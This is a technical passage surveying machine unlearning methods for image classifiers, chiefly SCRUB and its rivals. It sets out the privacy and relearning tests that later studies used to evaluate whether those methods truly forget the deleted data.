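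The reasoning is that a network that has forgotten some cats should do about as well on them as on cats it has never seen. The final network should recognise unseen cats only through what it learned from the retain set. But if the max epochs have also damaged its recognition of cats in general, the estimate will be too high.

Rewinding makes the most difference when the forget set is a small part of a class. After SCRUB removed 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class from a ResNet, the forget error was 71.7%, compared with 29.3% for retraining. The basic membership attack reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% on the original network, so SCRUB without rewinding was worse for privacy than leaving the network unchanged. Rewinding lowered the attack's accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 54.0% for retraining. It also lowered the forget error to 19.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points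 over three seeds. With an All-CNN, SCRUB's forget error was already near the retrained model's, and rewinding only lowered the attack's accuracy from 51.0% to 49.3%.

Rewinding cannot help if the forget error is still too low when SCRUB stops, because there is no better checkpoint to go back to. Kurmanji and colleagues say this can happen because they tune the method to protect accuracy on other images. Matching the error rate of a retrained network also may not be enough. In a test of forgetting 100 Lacuna-10 faces, a retrained All-CNN and SCRUB+R both still recognised nearly all of them. But the attack scored 57.7% on SCRUB+R, much closer to the original network's 59.0% than to the retrained network's 52.0%.

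### The 2023 comparison

Kurmanji and colleagues reused the datasets, networks and pre-training of the 2019 and 2020 experiments, and ran most tests with three seeds. They could run NTK forgetting only on the small five-class sets from 2020, which they call CIFAR-5 and Lacuna-5.

For the confusion test on CIFAR-5, they swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes. The table gives the share of test images from those two classes that each network misclassified after unlearning:

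| Method | ResNet | All-CNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 56.0% | 49.0% |
| Retrained model | 24.0% | 19.0% |
| Fisher forgetting | 51.5% | 56.8% |
| NTK forgetting | 37.5% | 36.7% |
| SCRUB | 19.0% | 26.0% |

Fisher noise removed little or none of the confusion, while NTK forgetting removed about half of what retraining would have. SCRUB did better than retraining on one network and worse on the other, so three seeds do not show that it is better overall. It could plausibly be better, though, because it can learn from mislabelled images that a retrained model never sees. If a cat is labelled "dog", moving the student away from "dog" may push it towards the right answer. This effect is useful for repairing a classifier, but under the 2019 definition it would count as information left over from the forget set.

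SCRUB ran about 2 to 8 times faster than retraining on the ten-class datasets, while Fisher forgetting ran 6 to 14 times slower. Results for Fisher forgetting also varied widely between studies. Kurmanji and colleagues found that it could make a ResNet forget a whole CIFAR-10 class, but with a test error of 26.4%, compared with 14.7% for retraining. In a similar task on a five-class subset, Goel and colleagues found that the network still assigned 94.6% of the forgotten images to the deleted class. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023), by contrast, the network forgot the deleted class completely, but its accuracy on retained images fell to 5.8%, compared with 82.1% for retraining. Different noise levels probably explain much of this variation.

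The ranking of NTK forgetting and SCRUB depends on the aim. For the bias-removal comparison, Kurmanji and colleagues removed 25 images of one class from the five-class sets and treated a higher forget error as better. These were ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the experiment did not involve an actual bias. The forget errors were:

| Dataset and network | Retrained | NTK | SCRUB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
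| CIFAR-5, ResNet | 28.8% | 22.4% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-5, All-CNN | 28.8% | 13.6% | 40.8% |
| Lacuna-5, ResNet | 4.8% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| Lacuna-5, All-CNN | 4.7% | 3.3% | 25.3% |

SCRUB produces the highest error in all four cases, which is the better result if the goal is to maximize error. If the goal is to match the retrained model, NTK forgetting is closer in three of the four, although a single image changes the error by 4 points. These figures are for SCRUB without rewinding. Kurmanji and colleagues did not compare NTK forgetting with SCRUB+R on privacy, because they ran their privacy attacks, including a stronger one that models each example separately, on datasets too large for NTK forgetting.

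The paper's largest test used a VGG network with 138 million parameters on CIFAR-100. After forgetting a whole class with SCRUB+R, the network had a test error of 37.6%, close to the retrained model's 36.9%. Matching the retrained model was harder with small forget sets. With 10 images to forget, the forget error was 40% for SCRUB+R and 19% for retraining. With 20 images, the two were much closer, at 23% and 19.5%.

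Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge that SCRUB has no theoretical guarantee, which may rule it out for some uses. Its opposing objectives make training unstable and hard to tune. They also describe their models and datasets as fairly small and leave transformers for future work. They trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering images during training, so their original networks overfitted more than a state-of-the-art classifier would. The comparison may look different on networks that memorise less.

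A later re-test suggests that SCRUB's performance depends a good deal on tuning. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques* (Safa, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) ran SCRUB with mostly default settings on a ResNet-18. SCRUB preserved accuracy better than any other method tested when forgetting a CIFAR-100 class. When it was used to forget a random 5% of CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained images fell to 83% of its original level, while accuracy on the forgotten images rose slightly.

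### Related methods

Kurmanji and colleagues introduced a simpler baseline, NegGrad+, in the same paper. It needs no teacher and fine-tunes the original network on $\beta L_r-(1-\beta)L_f$, where $L_r$ and $L_f$ are the ordinary losses on the retain and forget sets, so it lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss. They used $\beta=0.95$ for the small datasets and 0.9999 for the larger ones, and smaller values quickly made training diverge. When used to make a ResNet forget 100 CIFAR-10 images, NegGrad+ raised the error on those images to 45.3%, but it also raised test error from 17.4% to 21.7%.

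f-SCRUB, by contrast, keeps SCRUB's structure and changes the distance $d$. The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which compare two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio between their probabilities. Some members of the family have a maximum value, unlike KL, so the choice affects how strongly training pushes the student away from the teacher. Bagheri, Karimian and Aminian (2025), in *f-SCRUB*, study how different choices affect unlearning.

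Chundawat and colleagues proposed the "bad teacher" method in 2022. The student learns from a competent teacher on the retain set, and on the forget set it learns to copy a second teacher that has learned nothing, such as a network with random weights. Kurmanji and colleagues had to test their own version because no code was available. They found it 16 to 20 times faster than retraining, but after they used it to make a ResNet forget 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network misclassified 14.5% of the retained images.

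Copying an ignorant teacher can also overshoot. Foster and colleagues removed the pictures of the sea from a broader class of images. A membership attack labelled 52% of them as training data for a retrained ResNet, but none for the bad-teacher model, so the Streisand effect is a risk here too. The forgotten class may also be easy to recover. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one relearning attack restored accuracy on the forgotten class to at least 70% for each of ten classes, in most cases from zero. Tests on outputs alone can miss such problems. In *RULER* (2026), which used tabular data, a one-teacher version passed such tests for all three sizes of forget set.

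Foster and colleagues' selective synaptic dampening again uses the diagonal of the Fisher matrix but adds no noise. It computes each weight's Fisher value on the forget set, $F_f$, and on all the training data, $F_D$. If $F_f>\alpha F_D$, it multiplies the weight by $\min(\lambda F_D/F_f,1)$; otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged. Foster and colleagues used $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$ in their ResNet experiments on CIFAR. With these settings, a weight with a Fisher value of 40 on the forget set and 2 on all the data would shrink to a twentieth of its size.

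The method changed only 1.7% of the weights to forget the rocket class of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on rockets fell to zero, while accuracy on the other classes was 74.5%, compared with 72.8% for retraining. The method took 0.4% to 3.8% as long as Fisher forgetting, and the training data can be discarded after $F_D$ is computed once.

The method is less convincing when the forget set is a random sample. With 100 random CIFAR-10 images, its forget accuracy was 93.6%, close to the retrained model's 94.1%, but the original model was already close at 95.3%. Safa and colleagues found that on random forget sets it left the ResNet's accuracy and attack scores unchanged. They suggest that the Fisher values of the forgotten and retained images are too similar to show which weights to shrink. Foster and colleagues note that the method offers no guarantee, that $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ need tuning, and that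 without a repair step it can handle only a limited number of requests before accuracy starts to fall.

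## 2024–2026: what stronger tests found

Most of the results above come from tests that use only a network's outputs and score the forget set as a whole. Since 2024, researchers have run attacks on individual images to test SCRUB, measured the network's internal features, used much larger datasets, and tried to recover forgotten classes. Only one of the studies below covers Fisher forgetting, and none covers NTK forgetting.

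### Attacks on one image at a time

The basic membership attack applies one rule to every image, such as a cut-off on the loss. But some images are much harder to classify than others. Suppose networks that have never seen a certain odd-looking dog give the correct label a probability of 20%, while networks that trained on it and then unlearned it give 60%. For a typical dog, the two figures are 95% and 85%. No single cut-off separates the forgotten images from the unseen ones, but an attacker who knows both figures for each dog can easily tell whether a network has unlearned that dog or never seen it.

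Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack on this idea. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the model under attack. For any given image, some shadow models train on it and then unlearn it, while others never see it. The attacker records the probability $p$ that each one gives the correct label and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then fits one normal distribution to the "forgotten" group and another to the "never seen" group. If the real model gives the value $o$, the probability that it once trained on the image is

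$$\frac{N(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)}{N(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)+N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}$$

where $f$ marks the forgotten group and $u$ the unseen one. Take the odd-looking dog again, with a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. If the real model gives the correct label a probability of 50%, then $o=0$ and the formula gives 71%. After perfect unlearning the two distributions would be identical, and the attacker would be right half the time. This means that the comparison with retraining is already part of the test.

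Kurmanji and colleagues had tried a version of this attack in 2023, with 256 shadow models, and SCRUB did well. Two of them, Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou, then worked on the 2024 test, whose results were less favourable to SCRUB. The 2024 team trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. From each network they made 40 unlearned models, each forgetting a different set of 200 dog pictures. Half of the resulting 10,240 models served as shadow models and half as targets.

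Before unlearning, the basic attack and the per-example attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB, the basic attack was right less than 55% of the time, but the per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. For example, if the basic attack scored 54%, the per-example attack would score between 58% and 62%. So SCRUB removed much of the exposure, but less than the usual test suggested. Under either attack, the two best methods were SCRUB and one that fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the basic attack may still be good enough for choosing between them.

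The effect of unlearning varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. Every method made some of the forgotten images easier to detect than before unlearning. More than half of the retained images also became easier to detect with SCRUB and the sparse method, and nearly 70% did with NegGrad+. Hayes and colleagues think retained images became more exposed because these methods fine-tune on the retain set, which lets the network memorise it further. If so, the step that protects accuracy reduces privacy for people who never asked for deletion. Hayes and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with differential privacy instead.

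Changing the stopping point is unlikely to be an easy fix. SCRUB targets the right average error on the forget set, but a network forgets different images at different speeds, so any one stopping point is too early for some and too late for others. Hayes and colleagues tried individual stopping points with a simpler unlearning method on a language model that had memorised 100 random strings. They dropped each string from unlearning once its probability had fallen to the level expected for an unseen string. Many of the dropped strings still became less likely, probably because the model was learning to assign lower probability to random strings in general. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

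This attacker knows the training and unlearning algorithms, has data from the same source, and can train hundreds of networks. Hayes and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that privacy tests should assume the worst case. Even for one image that the attack usually identified correctly, it failed on 10 of 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training batches. A better attack may exist, because the two groups do not always follow normal distributions.

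Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) reported a more favorable result for SCRUB in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*. They repeated a membership attack after every epoch of unlearning on two image and two tabular datasets, with 20% of the training data as the forget set. They had deliberately overtrained the networks to make them more vulnerable to the attack. SCRUB gave the most balanced protection of the three methods they compared, with little effect on the exposure of the retained data.

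This does not necessarily contradict the 2024 result. Tsiolakis and colleagues trained one attack classifier on the outputs of five shadow models and used it for all examples. Its average accuracy can stay the same while half of the retained examples become more exposed and the other half less. They also found that success depended on the network's capacity and very strongly on the learning rate, so settings that protect one network may fail on another.

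### How much the forgotten images look like unseen ones

Because a failed attack proves little, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, proposed a score that needs no attack classifier or shadow models. It uses features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before it chooses a label. The score treats the features of the forgotten images as a mixture:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{forgotten}}\approx(1-\rho)\,\mathcal F_{\text{training}}+\rho\,\mathcal F_{\text{unseen}}$$

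and finds the $\rho$ that fits best. If some feature averages 0 on training images, 10 on unseen images and 7.6 on forgotten ones, then that feature alone would suggest a $\rho$ of 76%. The full method compares whole distributions instead of single averages. These are the scores in four of the eight settings they tested, which included CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10:

| Dataset, network and share forgotten | Retrained | SCRUB | Fine-tuning | Fisher |
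| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% | 89.8% | 76.3% | 63.0% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, 10% | 94.0% | 77.6% | 61.8% | 34.9% |
| CINIC-10, ResNet-50, 10% | 92.3% | 63.3% | 68.7% | 45.0% |
| CINIC-10, vision transformer, 5% | 92.1% | 62.4% | 59.0% | 44.8% |

If the score had no error, the retrained model would get 100%, because it never trained on the forgotten images. Its shortfall of 6 to 10 points is error in the score, so the other methods should be compared with the retrained model rather than with 100%. SCRUB scored 14 to 30 points below the retrained model but did better than fine-tuning in seven of the eight settings. Fisher forgetting came last in all eight.

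SCRUB may have only partly forgotten every image, so the score does not mean that it completely forgot 76% of them and remembered the rest. Some images may also now produce outputs unlike those for either training images or unseen images, since SCRUB only pushes their outputs away from the teacher's. A mixture of the two groups would describe such images badly.

### What the features still contain

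Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, confirmed that changing only a network's final layer, which turns features into labels, can be enough to pass the usual test of class unlearning. When they let SCRUB update only the final layer of a ResNet-18, leaving the features exactly as they were in the original model, accuracy on the one forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to 0%. Accuracy on the other classes was 93.1%, compared with 91.4% when SCRUB could change the whole network.

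To see what the features contain, they used a linear probe. The tester freezes the unlearned network, trains a new final layer on all the data, including the forgotten classes, and measures its accuracy on test images of those classes. The results for SCRUB on the full network were:

| Forgotten classes | Original | Retrained | SCRUB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 77.4% | 74.8% |
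| 3 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 67.3% | 78.2% |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.0% | 85.2% | 72.4% |
| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.9% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| 1 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 60.8% | 46.4% | 56.0% |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66.1% | 30.4% | 56.9% |

SCRUB's ordinary accuracy on the forgotten classes was at most 5.5% in all six cases, so the probe recovered a great deal. But it did the same for the retrained model, which had never seen those classes, because features learned from cats and horses also work well for recognizing dogs. A probe accuracy of 75% is therefore weak evidence of incomplete forgetting by itself, and for a single CIFAR class the probe recovered no more from SCRUB's features than from the retrained model's. The clearest evidence against SCRUB is the last row, where the retrained model's features are much less useful for the 20 missing classes and SCRUB's are not.

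As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose tying each class's final-layer weights to that class's average features, so that the network cannot forget by changing the final layer alone. With this change, the probe's accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell from 74.8% to 60.7% for SCRUB. But the network's ordinary accuracy on the class rose from 0% to 33.8%, so it failed the simple test it had passed before. The probe's accuracy is also well below the retrained model's 77.4%, which is an improvement if the aim is to erase a concept, but not if the aim is to match retraining.

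### SCRUB on ImageNet

The 2023 experiments with SCRUB used small images and removed at most one class at a time. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) removed 100 to 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50. The classes were chosen at random or by their similarity to another dataset, such as a collection of 200 bird species. When classes are removed at random, many similar ones remain, and the retrained network learns much the same features as the original. Removing all the classes that resemble birds changes the features more.

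These are the accuracies on the training images:

| Forgotten ImageNet classes | SCRUB, forgotten classes | SCRUB, retained classes | Retrained, retained classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 at random | 1.1% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| 100 most like the bird species | 0.0% | 3.5% | 74.9% |
| 100 most like home and office objects | 0.0% | 0.1% | 76.2% |
| 300 at random | 55.6% | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| 300 most like the bird species | 0.2% | 3.9% | 76.9% |

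SCRUB successfully removed 100 random classes, but the network's accuracy on the remaining classes fell by almost 9 percentage points. When the classes to be forgotten were similar, SCRUB left the network unusable.

Poor tuning may explain part of this. Kim and colleagues tuned each method on random classes and reused the settings for similar ones. Even without a retrained model for comparison, a developer would see immediately that the network no longer recognised the retained images, and would try again with a lower learning rate or fewer max epochs.

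But the last two rows suggest that a developer would have to tune SCRUB again for each kind of request, and each attempt takes computing time. The settings used for 300 random classes were too weak, since the network still recognised more than half of the forgotten images, but the same settings wiped out almost everything when the 300 classes resembled birds. With reused settings, two other methods always kept accuracy on retained classes within 4 points of the retrained model's. One of them, pseudo-labelling, trains the network to give each forgotten image the most likely label among the remaining classes. It took 30 minutes to forget 100 random classes, compared with 330 for SCRUB and 4,667 for retraining.

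Kim and colleagues suspect that the cause is the term in SCRUB's loss that has no lower bound, which can make training unstable when there is a lot to forget. Pseudo-labelling has no such term. But a bounded loss is not enough to prevent damage, because training on random labels also has a bounded loss and still reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 14.3%, even when the forgotten classes were chosen at random.

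The type of network also matters. When SCRUB was used to forget 100 random classes, accuracy on the retained classes was 28.0% for a Swin transformer and 0.1% for a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Retraining gave 90.0% and 92.7%, respectively. Both networks are about the same size as the ResNet-50, so the number of weights cannot explain the difference.

Even where the network kept most of its accuracy after SCRUB, its features moved further from the retrained model's. Kim and colleagues compared features using a similarity score that is 100 for a perfect match. On three other image collections, the original ResNet-50 scored 90, 82 and 82 against the network retrained without 100 random classes. After SCRUB, the scores were 69, 64 and 53. A membership attack based on the network's confidence did not reveal this change, since it classified 99% of the forgotten images as unseen.

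### Bringing forgotten classes back

Relearn-time tests use the original forget set. Newer tests give the tester much less to work with. *Source-Free Class Relearning* compares two of them on a ResNet-18. One uses five real images of the forgotten class, and the other uses no images at all, only the network's weights and the identity of the class. Both change just the final layer. The table gives the accuracy on test images of the forgotten class, averaged over ten classes, each forgotten separately:

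| Dataset | Model | Before relearning | With five images | With no images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 0.0% | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SCRUB | 0.0% | 1.4% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 0.0% | 39.6% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SCRUB | 1.0% | 47.2% | 75.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Retrained | 0.0% | 4.2% | 39.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SCRUB | 0.0% | 59.2% | 35.8% |

As with the linear probe, the retrained model can recover a class it has never seen, so only recovery beyond the retrained model's is evidence against SCRUB. On CIFAR-10, the SCRUB model recovered the class about as much as the retrained model, or less. On CIFAR-100, the test without images restored the SCRUB model's accuracy on the class to 75.0%, 28 points higher than the retrained model's. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap was 55 points in the test with five images, but there was no gap in the test without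 images. Passing one relearning test therefore does not prove that a network has forgotten the class.

SCRUB still compares well with some newer methods. On CIFAR-10, the test without images restored accuracy on a forgotten class to 95.2% on average after DELETE, a distillation method from 2025, compared with 33.2% after SCRUB. When SCRUB was used to forget five or ten CIFAR-100 classes together, the same test recovered nothing, as with the retrained model. According to the paper, the test is less reliable for several classes because it relies on a guess about which class each artificial example represents.

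Both tests also require access to the weights, so they matter most for a developer who publishes a model and less for one who only lets customers send it images.

Unlearning may also be reversed without an attacker. According to *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Siddiqui and colleagues showed in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) that fine-tuning an image classifier on the retain set alone can reverse the unlearning of individual examples. They propose making unlearning more durable with a regulariser that acts directly on the weights. Without such protection, a developer who unlearns a few images and then continues training on the remaining data could accidentally reverse the unlearning.
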